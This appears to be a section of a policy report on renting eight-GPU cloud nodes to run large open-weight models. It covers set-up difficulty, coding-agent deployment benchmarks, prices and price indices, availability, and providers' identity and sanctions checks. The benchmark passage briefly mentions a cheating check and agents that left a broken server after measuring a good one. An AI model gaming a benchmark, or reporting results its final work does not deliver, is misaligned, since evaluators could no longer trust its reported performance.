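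Shan and colleagues describe a problem worse than a server that fails to start, because it is harder to notice. Part of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving engine, was built only for models with an internal width of 4,096, and V4-Pro's is 7,168. At first the engine stopped with an error. NVIDIA's engineers then removed the check that produced the error, and for more than a week the engine generated corrupted text from V4-Pro without reporting an error, until SemiAnalysis supplied a fix. A customer could easily have blamed the model. Testing the model on questions with known answers guards against this. The vLLM project did so when it ran V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X, and the model got about 95% right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

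That episode was an exception among the most popular tools. vLLM announced support for V4 when DeepSeek released it, and Shan and colleagues found that most of the recipes for vLLM and its rival SGLang worked on NVIDIA GPUs without major trouble on the first day. But the only working recipe for AMD's chips gave each user 1 or 2 tokens per second, and AMD's engineers took 26 days to make it more than a hundred times faster.

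Nanos and colleagues had to configure SSH access to their rented containers on Vast.ai by hand and had no control over the host system. NVIDIA's recipes need Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers, which a renter can't set up from inside a container. Lambda's Docker command probably won't work inside a container either, so the renter has to choose vLLM's image when renting or install vLLM directly.

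The GPU driver is harder to work around because the host controls it. *Is there a way to perform DeepSeek-V4-Flash inference using vLLM*, a thread on vLLM's forum, describes a server with eight H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) whose driver was too old for the vLLM release it needed. The reply suggests a compatibility mode but doesn't guarantee that the model will run. Someone who owns the machine can update the driver, but someone renting a container can only ask the host to do it.

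Marketplace machines also vary in ways that a listing may not show. Nanos and colleagues called reliability and performance on Vast.ai unpredictable, and a host with a slow internet connection can add hours to the download. Eight GPUs in one machine don't always have fast links between them. In another forum thread, *vLLM hangs during worker initialization on Blackwell PCIe GPUs*, a user with a multi-GPU server reports that vLLM hung at start-up because of the method it used to exchange data between GPUs. The server had only ordinary PCIe connections, and adding one option fixed the problem.

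Models that need two nodes are much harder to run. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that serves the model commercially, lists two B200 nodes as the alternative to one B300 node. The two B200 nodes have more memory in total, but they are the worse choice because the network between them is much slower than the links within each node. Each B200 can send 900 GB per second to the others in its node, according to SemiAnalysis, whereas a typical 400-gigabit network port carries 50 GB per second, an eighteenth as much. Shan and colleagues found the same limit in their tests of V4-Pro, where groups of eight GPUs joined by InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, performed worse than racks in which 72 GPUs share the faster links.

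Using several nodes also creates new ways to fail. According to vLLM, leaving out a single option on the first node of one four-node set-up makes every request hang, even though the server reports that it is healthy. Even specialists need time to get such systems running well. DaoCloud's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes a team of engineers running a compressed GLM-5.2 on three B300 nodes. They began at nearly 40 milliseconds per token, twice their target, and reached the target only after lengthy tuning.

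Recipes rarely record such failures, and not every published recipe has been run. vLLM is unusually open about this. Its V4-Pro page marks one configuration as never validated end to end. For another, it relies on outside tests and includes a note that nobody ran it on a GPU for the update. A published recipe is good evidence that the model can run on that hardware with those versions, but weaker evidence that it can run on a different host. It also doesn't show how many attempts the engineers needed.

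### How much skill it takes

Following a recipe on a suitable node requires roughly the ability to use a Linux terminal, manage an SSH key and read an error message, but no knowledge of how the model works. *using a large open coding model without a gpu* (2026) describes one developer's experience with Devstral 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, on a service that rents GPUs by the second. The developer expected to spend a while learning vLLM but found that it "took no time at all". Devstral 2 is a fifth the size of DeepSeek-V3 and the service handled much of the set-up, so a full node would take more work, but mostly of the same kind.

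Coding agents can now do part of the deployment work. AMD publishes instructions that let Claude Code identify a server's GPUs, over SSH if necessary, and start a model from a one-sentence request. AMD's example uses a 9-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's *Teaching a coding agent to deploy production endpoints on Amazon SageMaker* describes deployment as "mostly repetitive work", which is the kind agents tend to handle well.

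*InferenceBench* (2026) is one of two benchmarks that test agents on harder versions of the task. Agents had two hours, one H100 and no starter code to deliver a working server for a 7-billion-parameter model and make it as fast as they could. Of 180 runs, 117 (65%) passed both the accuracy check and the check for cheating. Another 18 ended with a server or runtime failure, and some agents left a broken server after measuring a good one earlier. Agents chose vLLM in 94% of runs. The best agent made the model 8 times as fast as a plain baseline, compared with 4 times for vLLM's default settings and 11.5 times for a simple automated search through vLLM's options.

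Those agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer ones have since replaced. In November, *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and nine others on a much harder task. Each agent started from a minimal server, without internet access, and had eight hours to build its own system for serving models of up to 27 billion parameters on one or two GPUs. Of 33 runs, 22 produced a system that passed verification, and 13 of those beat the better of vLLM and SGLang. Claude Sonnet 5.5's best system earned almost five times as much per dollar of GPU time as vLLM. The open-weight models did poorly. Kimi K3 passed two of its three runs without beating the established software, and GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed none.

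OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code. Writing new serving code for a frontier laboratory is very different from running a published command, so the 25% rate is more relevant to developing serving software such as vLLM than to installing it.

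None of these tests used a model large enough to fill an eight-GPU node. Larger models take longer to start, which slows an agent's usual trial and error. If each start takes 15 to 90 minutes, an agent gets one to eight attempts in InferenceBench's two hours. *A2Optimizer* (2026), by researchers at a2sys and the Korean university KAIST, similarly argues that the bottleneck in tuning is now testing candidates on real GPUs rather than writing code, so their system tries most candidates in a simulator first.

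On this evidence, a person with ordinary technical skills can start a full-size model in an afternoon if a current recipe matches the rented node. A person without those skills probably can too with a late-2026 coding agent, since copying a recipe and fixing a version error are easier than what the best agents did in ServerBench. Expertise still matters for two-node deployments, models without a recipe and getting the most out of expensive hardware. The developer who brought GLM-5.2 to 480 tokens per second used an engine that did not yet support the model and ran into three obstacles, one of them permanent.

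## Price records: what a node costs per hour and per month

In autumn 2026, an on-demand node of eight H200s, enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GLM-5.3, cost about $30 to $85 an hour, depending on the provider. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a node of eight B300s, which cost $72 an hour at RunPod.

### Listed prices

The RunPod prices below come from RunPod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* as of 21 November 2026, and the Lambda prices from Lambda's *AI cloud pricing* as of 15 October. Most of the others come from Peterson's (2026) comparison of twelve providers, *NVIDIA H200 Price Comparison (November 2026)*. Peterson writes for Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs and advertises its own cheaper machines on the same page, but the comparison's H200 price for RunPod matches RunPod's own. The B300 price at Nebius, a large neocloud, comes from a Chinese news item, TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

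| Provider | GPU | Per GPU-hour | Node per hour | Node for 720 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RunPod, Secure Cloud | H200 | $5.29 | $42.32 | $30,470 | RunPod |
| RunPod, Secure Cloud | B200 | $7.99 | $63.92 | $46,022 | RunPod |
| RunPod, Secure Cloud | B300 | $8.99 | $71.92 | $51,782 | RunPod |
| Lambda | H100 | $3.99 | $31.92 | $22,982 | Lambda |
| Lambda | B200 | $6.69 | $53.52 | $38,534 | Lambda |
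| Vast.ai (median) | H200 | $3.85 | $30.80 | $22,176 | Peterson |
| Nebius | H200 | $5.40 | $43.20 | $31,104 | Peterson |
| Nebius | B300 | $9.50 | $76.00 | $54,720 | TMTPost |
| Amazon | H200 | $7.91 | $63.28 | $45,562 | Peterson |
| Microsoft | H200 | $10.60 | $84.80 | $61,056 | Peterson |

Lambda's H100 node is one of the cheapest here, but its 640 GB of memory cannot hold a 671-billion-parameter model such as DeepSeek-V3 at its released precision. Lambda lists no H200s, so running that model there requires the B200 node, which costs nearly $22 an hour more. Lambda's price list doesn't label its tables by number of GPUs, but the processor, memory and disk figures in the row priced at $6.69 per GPU-hour match those of its eight-B200 node. A single B200 costs slightly more per GPU, at $6.99 an hour. These prices exclude sales tax.

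The Vast.ai price is the least certain. Peterson took the median of six verified hosts in the United States and Canada, whose hourly prices ran from $3.63 to $5.54 per GPU with 100 GB of storage. At those rates, an eight-GPU node would cost $29 to $44 an hour. But a host may charge a different rate for a full node, and with only six hosts, there may not be one free. RunPod's Community Cloud, where an H200 starts at $3.59 an hour, has the same problem.

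Vast.ai customers also pay for data transfer. CCIR's *Vast.ai Observatory* (2026), part of a research site that tracks GPU prices, found that hosts charge between $0 and $50 per terabyte for outbound data. Sending text costs almost nothing even at the top rate. If a host also charged $50 per terabyte for inbound data, downloading DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 would cost about $45, more than an hour's rent.

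Renting several linked nodes costs more per GPU than renting a single node. RunPod charges $9.59 an hour for each B200 in a cluster, 20% above its single-machine price. Two B200 nodes for Kimi K3 would cost about $153 an hour, more than twice the price of the single B300 node that runs the model better. Two H200 nodes would cost about $102 an hour.

### Three bills

These bills are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 on RunPod's H200 node at $42.32 an hour. They are based on estimates of 24 minutes to 2 hours to download the model and 15 to 20 minutes each time it loads, in line with the times above. Storage is 1,300 GB, roughly what NVIDIA reserves for the model.

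| | One evening, 4 hours of use | 22 days of 8 hours (176 hours) | Full month (720 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time | $169 | $7,448 | $30,470 |
| Paid waiting | $28–$99 | $250–$395 | included |
| Storage | about $1 | $65–$230 | $130 |
| Total | about $200–$270 | about $7,800–$8,100 | about $30,600 |

RunPod bills by the second, so a customer who stops after one evening owes nothing more for the GPUs. On a slow connection, more than a third of the evening's bill is for time spent waiting for the model. If loading took the 90 minutes that NVIDIA allowed for the preview version, the wait could cost $148. Over a full month's rental, the wait takes up less than 0.5% of the time.

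The 176-hour bill assumes that the customer shuts down the GPUs every night but keeps the weights. RunPod charges $0.05 per GB per month for more than a terabyte of standard network storage, or about $65 a month for this model. Keeping the weights on a volume disk costs about $230, because the rate doubles to $0.20 per GB when the machine is idle. Either option is cheaper than downloading the model again every morning, which would add $370 to $1,860 in GPU time over the month. Keeping the files doesn't reserve the GPUs, so another customer may be using them the next day.

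Kimi K3.1 Pro costs more to try. Four hours on RunPod's B300 node cost $288, and the 1,561 GB download adds $50 to $250, not counting loading time.

Buying makes sense only for someone who will use the node nearly all the time. Peterson prices an eight-H200 system at $293,000, though the same page elsewhere gives $350,000 to $450,000. At $293,000, the purchase pays for itself against a rent of $31.92 an hour in 1.1 years of continuous use, or 3.3 years at eight hours a day. Those estimates include electricity but leave out rack space and staff. Against RunPod's higher rent, continuous use would recover the $293,000 in about ten months.

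### Tokens per dollar

Lambda's test of V4-Pro on eight B200s produced 912 tokens per second for 32 simultaneous requests. At $53.52 an hour, that is about 61,000 output tokens per dollar, or $16 per million. If only one person uses the node, and the model generates 50 tokens per second for a quarter of each hour and is idle between requests, it produces 45,000 tokens an hour. That is about 840 tokens per dollar, or nearly $1,200 per million.

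The $16 leaves out the prompts, which were four times as long as the answers in Lambda's test. Counting both, the busy node costs about $3.30 per million tokens. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis was paying an average of about $5 per million tokens in early 2026, apparently mostly for Anthropic's closed models. A busy node can therefore compete with a hosted API on price, but a node with one user costs far more per token.

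### The price rise of 2026

Lambda's H100 node is a good guide to how prices have changed, because the hardware is the same. At the end of 2025 it cost $17,222 a month, according to WHTop's *Lambda.ai On-demand 8x NVIDIA H100 SXM, $ 17,222.40/mo. on Linux Cloud*, which works out at $2.99 per GPU-hour. Alpha One Index's *Cloud GPU Pricing Index* (2026) still listed it at $2.99 per GPU-hour on 28 February. By October Lambda was charging $3.99, a third more.

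Contract prices had begun to rise earlier. SemiAnalysis found that the one-year contract price of an H100 rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It attributed the increase mainly to coding agents, image and video generation, and the spread of open-weight models. Memory chips had also become much more expensive, which raised the price of new servers and led some operators to delay or abandon purchases. Many observers had expected H100 rents to fall as newer chips arrived.

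The B200's price rose faster. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) reported that, on an index compiled by the company Ornn, it climbed from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. Tunguz linked the jumps to frontier model releases but acknowledged that the match was imperfect and that supply also mattered.

Ornn's H100 price peaked at $2.94 on 25 May and fell by between 3% and 9% soon afterwards, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). In the autumn, several neoclouds raised their list prices. Nebius added 17% to 21% to its GPU prices from 1 October. RunPod raised the H200 from $4.59 to $5.29 on 9 October, which added about $4,000 to the monthly cost of an H200 node. RunPod's H100 price also seems to have risen in November, from $3.99 in Peterson's comparison of 4 November to $4.39 on RunPod's own page on 21 November.

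Peterson's average H200 price across eleven providers rose by only 11 cents between 5 August and 3 November, from $5.95 to $6.06. The increases at Nebius and RunPod alone would have raised it slightly more. Customers of those two companies saw increases of 15% to 20%, while most other providers' list prices stayed the same.

### Why price indices disagree

In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour by one measure and $3.53 by another. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) explains that the lower figure comes from completed rentals and gives more weight to the larger ones. The higher figure is the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers. Large customers can usually negotiate, and the median includes advertised prices even if nobody pays them. Someone renting one node from a web page should expect to pay the advertised price.

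The price also depends on contract length. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reports a surveyed range of $2.10 to $2.70 per hour for one-year H100 contracts in April 2026. Customers on such contracts typically prepay a quarter of the total. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, a node costs about $165,000 for the year, with $41,000 due in advance.

An index's formula can hide a price rise. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100 combines list prices with its contract survey and gives hyperscalers extra weight. It went from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 in March 2026, while the one-year contract price rose by 38%. SemiAnalysis attributes this to list prices, which often change only after the contract market has moved. Providers set an on-demand price and keep it for months, so when demand rises, the machines are fully rented before the price goes up.

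Tunguz writes that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, which seems to contradict this, but the two claims are about different kinds of price. Ornn's index tracks completed transactions, which can respond to demand at once, while SemiAnalysis describes posted prices.

CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method for another index, leaves out the hyperscalers. The index averages list prices from RunPod, Vast.ai, Lambda and other providers after converting the price of each multi-GPU machine to a price per GPU, so it cannot show whether eight GPUs in one machine cost more than eight separate ones. To keep out errors, the draft also temporarily excludes any provider whose average price changes by more than 33% at once. A real increase as large as Lambda's could trigger this rule if it were made in one step.

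The most puzzling figures are the "implied" prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which on 28 November were $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. The article doesn't explain how they were calculated. Its H200 price is 2.3 times its H100 price, whereas Peterson found an average difference of 13% at providers that rent out both. RunPod's list prices are a better basis for a budget because customers can rent at them.

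Several of these sources have a financial interest in the market. RunPod, Lambda, Nebius and Thunder Compute rent out GPUs. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges some rentals between providers and AI companies. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* that Ornn's index is to be the basis for futures contracts on GPU prices. These interests don't make the list prices doubtful, because customers pay them. Forecasts of further price rises deserve more caution, especially when they come from companies that want customers to sign long contracts now.

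### Spot and reserved discounts

Spot rental can cut the price by a quarter to a half. In February 2026, Alpha One Index listed spot discounts on the H100 of 24% at RunPod's Community Cloud, 36% at Amazon and 39% at Google. On Vast.ai, interruptible machines cost less than half the on-demand price, according to CostBench's *All Vast.ai Plans &amp; Pricing*. At half the median H200 price, a node would cost about $15 an hour, plus the charge for time spent reloading the model after each interruption.

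Spot prices can also rise sharply when GPUs are scarce. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 per GPU-hour for spot B200s, or $112 an hour for an eight-GPU node. RunPod's *The GPU supply supercycle is here* advised customers not to rely on spot machines for production work and recommended commitments, which RunPod sells, instead.

Vast.ai offers up to 50% off for commitments of one, three or six months, according to CostBench. Committing doesn't necessarily save money at Lambda, where clusters of 16 B200s, rented for between two weeks and a year, cost $9.86 per GPU-hour, 47% more than the on-demand node. Part of the difference pays for the network between the nodes, but RunPod charges only 20% extra for its clusters. Lambda's on-demand price may therefore be below what customers would pay, which would make those nodes hard to get.

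### Whether a node is available

The prices above apply only if a node is available to rent. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (September 2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that "GPU supply has gone to zero". They gave no figure with that remark, and their review covers managed clusters for companies with large budgets, not single machines rented by the hour. The remark can't be literally true of every provider, but it fits other evidence of a severe shortage.

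SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that on-demand rental was sold out for every type of GPU, and its price table lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. Customers who already had machines were keeping them. When SemiAnalysis looked for eight nodes of H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing left. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped selling single nodes. Others presumably still had single nodes to rent at least some of the time, since the developer who sped up GLM-5.2 got one with eight B200s from Lambda in June.

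CCIR's *Availability Observatory* (2026) has the best count of availability, based on live listings from 19 GPU clouds. On 3 May, 48 of its 292 combinations of GPU type and region (16%) were available. That count mixes nine types of chip, and a listing may be for one GPU. A node needs eight free GPUs in the same machine, so the share for full nodes was probably lower. The figure also predates most of the autumn price rises and doesn't measure how long a customer would have had to wait.

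Large AI companies have since taken more of the supply. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*, reports that Anthropic committed about $35 billion to Lambda and $45 billion to another neocloud, Nscale, during 2026. If the Lambda commitment takes up existing machines as well as new ones, fewer will be left for customers who rent a single node.

Some providers still advertise immediate access. Vast.ai promises H200s "in minutes, with no waitlists" on its page *Rent NVIDIA H200*, and Lambda offers its machines on a first-come basis. Both offers can be accurate even when full nodes are hard to find, because they cover only the machines that are free at the time. Someone who can wait a few days, accept any region and use several providers is much more likely to get a node than someone who needs a particular one this evening. For a customer with $200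 to $300 to spend on one evening, finding a free node may be harder than paying for it, if the provider lets a new account spend that much.

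## Providers' own documents: what a new customer must show

A new RunPod account can spend up to $80 an hour, according to RunPod's *Billing overview*. A node of eight B300s costs $71.92 an hour on RunPod, so a customer could in principle run Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day they sign up. The published conditions are that the customer's payment goes through, they pay an hour's rent in advance and they accept the terms of service. The billing page lists no requirement for customers who pay by card to show an identity document.

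Other providers set other conditions, and "identity check" can mean several different procedures. A provider may collect a name that the customer types in, or verify that name against a passport or a bank's records. It may screen the customer by comparing the name with government lists of people and companies under sanctions. It may also limit what a new account can spend or monitor what customers do with the machines. GPU rental companies rely mostly on payment methods and spending limits, whereas a bank has to collect and verify names before it does much else.

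### Names and payment methods

Vast.ai requires a verified email address and a deposit of at least $5, which customers can pay by card or in cryptocurrency through BitPay or Crypto.com. According to its *Billing* page, the "Bill To" line on invoices shows the account's email address unless the customer adds a name. The company's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists many details it may collect, including postal address, telephone number and date of birth. Users can refuse to provide any of them, though they may lose some features, so Vast.ai may not have these details for a typical renter.

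Lambda requires a credit card before a customer can launch anything, and places a $10 hold on it to check that it is valid. Lambda's *Managing billing* rules out debit and prepaid cards. Lambda also requires a billing address, because it charges sales tax based on where the customer lives. One likely reason for the stricter card rules is that Lambda invoices weekly, after the customer has used the machines. If the card failed after a B200 node had run for a full week, Lambda would lose about $9,000. RunPod and Vast.ai take payment in advance, so a customer who can't pay runs out of credit.

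Latitude.sh is the only one of the four providers that mentions a government ID for ordinary customers. After it places a $5 hold on a card, the customer can either upload an ID through Stripe Identity, the payment company Stripe's verification service, or buy $100 of credit. Until then, the account has limited functions.

Several general cloud companies describe a customer's payment method as an identity check. Vultr says a valid payment method "verifies your identity", and the methods it accepts include cards, PayPal, Alipay and digital currencies. DigitalOcean's *Payment Methods* gives the same reason for requesting payment details. Google Cloud also uses payment details to verify identity, and keeps a payments profile with the customer's name, address and, where legally required, tax number. In some countries, it also asks new customers to verify a bank account.

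### What a card payment reveals, and to whom

The bank does most of the identity checking behind a card payment when it opens the cardholder's account, and very little of what it learns reaches the GPU company when the cardholder rents a node. The card number goes to a payment processor, usually Stripe, and the bank approves or declines the charge. Vast.ai never receives the number. RunPod's *Troubleshoot payment card declines* lists a billing address that doesn't match the bank's records as one cause of a declined payment, so the bank evidently compares addresses. But processors don't share the specific reason for a decline, and RunPod tells customers to ask their bank.

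Some card payments have an extra step called 3D Secure, in which the bank asks the payer to confirm the purchase. Alibaba Cloud says this step establishes that the payer is the legitimate cardholder, and that its system may require it when a payment looks risky. Lambda began requiring it for some cards when it changed its billing system. The step gives the provider better evidence that the payer is entitled to use the card, but the provider doesn't receive the bank's records on that person.

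The GPU company knows which machine an account rented and for how long, while the bank knows the customer's legal name. Investigators with legal authority can connect the two by asking the provider for the transaction and the bank for the cardholder. Vast.ai's privacy policy allows disclosure in response to a subpoena or court order, and the company keeps some personal information after a customer closes an account. These records help investigators who have a particular account to ask about after a crime, but they don't help a provider decide whether to rent to someone. If the card was stolen, the records lead to its owner instead of the thief.

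RunPod tells customers paying by cryptocurrency, which doesn't involve a card-issuing bank, to complete "any required KYC verification" before their first payment. It doesn't explain who requires the verification or above what amount. Taken literally, RunPod's documents mean that some cryptocurrency customers must provide more identification than anyone paying by card.

### Sanctions declarations and country lists

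Without a customer's name, a provider that holds only an email address has little to check against a sanctions list. Providers often have customers make a declaration instead. *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, from ConductAtlas, a service that records companies' terms, reproduces RunPod's clause. Customers declare that they are not on a US sanctions list or located in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or the Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine named in the clause. They also declare that they are not acting for anyone who is, or for the government of Venezuela. A false declaration is grounds for closing the account and may also break US sanctions law.

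GMI Cloud's *Sanctions and Export Control Compliance Policy* contains a similar declaration. SF Compute is a marketplace for blocks of GPU time. The declaration in its *Terms of Service* (2025) also covers the customer's officers, employees and agents, and the excluded countries include Belarus and Russia. Neither RunPod nor SF Compute names China, so a Chinese company that isn't on a list can truthfully make either declaration.

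Lambda accepts purchases only from sixteen named countries and territories and from the European Union, excluding Romania. The list includes Japan, Israel and Saudi Arabia but not mainland China, India or Russia. Lambda can enforce this rule more easily than a declaration because the card and billing address give some indication of where a customer is. But it can't use the rule to identify a sanctioned person who lives in a served country.

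US sanctions law applies to American companies whatever their sign-up pages contain. Some probably check customers' names against sanctions lists without announcing it, but a declaration alone doesn't show that anyone has checked.

### Spending limits and the price of a node

RunPod's limit of $80 an hour applies to the total cost of everything an account is running. That is enough for one node of any of the three types suitable for very large models, but not for two. Two H200 nodes would cost $84.64 an hour. Before RunPod's October price rise they would have cost $73.44, so if the limit was the same then, the rise cut the number of H200 nodes a new customer could run from two to one.

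An hourly limit also doesn't restrict how long a customer can rent, so a customer could run one B300 node for a month, and pay almost $52,000, without reaching it. RunPod describes the limit as protection against unexpected charges from faulty or runaway programs. It rises automatically as an account builds up a history, and customers who need a higher limit sooner can explain their use to the support team.

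Latitude.sh limits new customers on hourly plans to $100 and raises the limit to $500 "with consistent payments". Anyone who wants more has to talk to the sales team. The company doesn't specify the period the limit covers. If $100 is all a new customer can spend before building up a payment record, it would buy about 2.4 hours on an H200 node at RunPod's price. After DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 had downloaded and loaded, the customer would have between two minutes and an hour and forty minutes left to use it. At the same price, $500 would buy nearly 12 hours.

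Minimum deposits are a much weaker restraint. Vast.ai's $5 minimum would pay for about ten minutes of an H200 node at its median price. RunPod lets customers start with $10 but won't launch a machine until the account holds an hour's rent, which is $42.32 for an H200 node. Someone planning to spend $200 to $270 on an evening of running V4-Pro must deposit more than any of these minimums.

The hyperscalers are more restrictive. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets quotas in virtual processors instead of dollars. *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default quota of zero for every family of GPU machines. A reply on AWS's user forum to the question *Cloudformation for AMI with GPU fails with vCPU limit of 0?* gives the same starting quota for the "P" family, which includes the large data-centre GPUs, and adds that the quota grows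 with use.

A machine with eight B200s needs a quota of 192 virtual processors, and the user who asked the forum question had 8. To get more, a customer submits a request. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* advises naming the intended machines in the use-case description. Amazon appears to approve small increases automatically and review large ones, and it may turn down a request if the purpose is unclear. Each request covers a single region, and because nodes are scarce, a customer may need to apply in several.

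New Google customers get $300 of free-trial credit, enough for several hours on a GPU node, but they can't add GPUs or request a higher quota until they upgrade to a paid account. Google says in its documentation that quotas are meant to prevent sudden surges in use that would affect other customers. Vultr says it asks customers who want a higher limit to give the size of their organisation, describe what they will use the account for and type their name as a signature.

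A quota request gives a provider more information than a card payment does about what a customer wants the machine for. Staff who review the request can refuse it if the stated purpose is implausible, but a written description doesn't prove who wrote it.

### Monitoring and unpublished checks

Every provider meters its machines for billing, so it knows which GPUs a customer used and for how long. Vast.ai also charges for data transfer, so its records would show a download of around 900 GB, though a byte count doesn't identify the model.

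Terms of service differ on what else a company may examine. SF Compute reserves the right to monitor customers' data and their use of the marketplace to investigate fraud or check that they are following the terms. RunPod forbids the hosts who own its machines to inspect customers' data or analyse their usage, and removes any who do, but the rule doesn't cover what RunPod itself may examine. Vast.ai may compare personal details across accounts to find people who use several. Lambda bans cryptocurrency mining, but can enforce the ban only if it has some way to detect mining. None of these clauses requires a company to find out which language model a customer is running or what the customer asks it.

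Fraud screening is harder to assess from public documents because companies describe only small parts of it. Stripe reports that RunPod uses Stripe's fraud-detection product, Radar, along with automatic "fingerprinting" to stop fraudulent card payments and abuse of promotional offers. RunPod's payment success rate was 95.5% in the year to 28 February 2026, but Stripe doesn't break down the failures, which could include expired cards as well as suspected fraud. Lambda says it flags purchases made over a VPN as suspicious. Publishing more of these rules could help fraudsters avoid detection. Providers may also ask individual customers for documents when something looks wrong, so some customers may face stricter checks than the published ones.

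A dash in the table means the provider's sign-up, billing and account pages described above give no specific rule. The provider may still have one elsewhere.

| Provider | Details collected | Verification | Sanctions | Limit on a new account | Monitoring of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Email address; name optional on invoices | Email; payment by card or through a cryptocurrency firm | — | Prepaid balance, from $5 | May look for people with several accounts |
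| Lambda | Card details and billing address | Credit card with a $10 hold | Serves listed countries only | — | Bans cryptocurrency mining |
| RunPod | Payment details | Card payment; KYC "required" for some cryptocurrency payments | Customer's declaration | $80 an hour | Hosts may not inspect data or usage |
| Latitude.sh | Payment details; ID if the customer chooses | $5 card hold, then government ID or $100 of credit | — | $100, rising to $500 | — |
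| SF Compute | Account application | Company's own "onboarding process" | Customer's declaration | May cap card payments | May monitor use and customer data |
| AWS | Intended use, with a quota request | — | — | No GPUs until AWS grants a quota | — |

### Hosts and renters

On a marketplace, the owner of a machine may have to prove more than the person who rents it. RunPod requires every host in its Community Cloud to complete KYC verification, and larger hosts must also sign a provider agreement. Its *Community Cloud host program* is closed to new hosts, but existing ones can continue. RunPod's billing pages mention KYC for renters only in connection with cryptocurrency.

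Vast.ai checks some of its hosts just as closely. In *Become a Certified Data Center*, it asks for at least five GPU servers, a registered business and identity verification of the owners. Applicants send in passports or other government IDs, recent business records, and a contract or invoice that links the business to the data centre. Vast.ai also documents these hosts' ownership structure and source of funds, according to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*. The two pages differ on whether a host must hold the security certificate ISO 27001.

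Other hosts on Vast.ai can earn the label "verified", which refers to the machine. *Understanding Verification* explains that software tests the machine's uptime, network connection, drivers and GPU performance without human involvement. The six verified hosts behind Peterson's median H200 price may therefore have shown only that their machines work well. RunPod's documents confirm the difference between host and renter checks for all its Community Cloud hosts, while Vast.ai's confirm it only for certified data centres.

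Platforms have commercial reasons to check hosts first. A customer's data sits on the host's hardware, and business customers want to know that someone has vetted its owner. The platform also has to pay hosts, and RunPod does this through a Stripe product that splits the payments and handles compliance. A renter, by contrast, mostly poses a risk of non-payment. SF Compute's terms give no warranty about the "identity, character or conduct" of customers, so a GPU owner who sells time there can't assume that the marketplace has vouched for the buyer. Customer identification rules for cloud computing would apply to renters, while most of these marketplace checks apply to hosts.

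### Why providers ask for so little

Speed is the reason a provider gives most openly. Greg Wester, a product manager at RunPod, told Stripe that its users deploy GPU workloads "in under a minute" and that the checkout has to keep up. He also called every point of friction in the payment process "a growth bottleneck". Uploading a passport and waiting for approval would add such friction.

An open-weight model is the same on any suitable node, and customers who pay by the second have no contract to keep them with one company. If only one provider introduced an ID check, the delay could therefore send honest customers who were in a hurry to its competitors. The provider would also pay for each check before knowing whether the customer would spend $10 or $10,000, and would need staff to deal with people the system wrongly rejected. The providers' documents don't give cost as a reason for omitting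 ID checks, but cost must matter more to a company that accepts $5 deposits than to one selling year-long contracts.

Privacy is also a selling point, and a provider that stores copies of passports has to protect them from theft. Vast.ai tells customers that it doesn't see, store or process their card numbers.

The checks also reflect the losses that providers expect. Vultr wants protection from automated abuse, fraud and spam, DigitalOcean from spammers and bots, and Google from fraud. A customer who pays the bill but uses a model to attack someone else doesn't create a payment problem for the provider. Latitude.sh's choice between a government ID and $100 of credit fits the aim of preventing such losses, because either one discourages throwaway accounts, although only the ID identifies the customer.

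## Case reports and experiments: who rents this way and what has gone wrong

GPU companies that ask new customers for little more than a working payment card know little about those customers and publish even less. Public evidence on who rents GPUs comes from a few sales figures, developers' blog posts, Chinese procurement records and a round of security tests in which the testers could see other customers.

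### Researchers, start-ups and businesses

RunPod has more than $120 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Stripe. At RunPod's November list price for H200s, that would pay for about 2,600 GPUs running all year, or about 320 eight-GPU nodes. RunPod also rents out single GPUs and cheap consumer cards, so it probably rents out far fewer full nodes than that. Stripe doesn't say how many customers RunPod has or how many of them rent eight GPUs at a time.

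Developers who write about their rentals, such as the one who sped up GLM-5.2 on a Lambda node, mostly describe experiments. People who rent nodes to do harm don't usually write about it publicly, so these posts can't show what share of renters is harmless.

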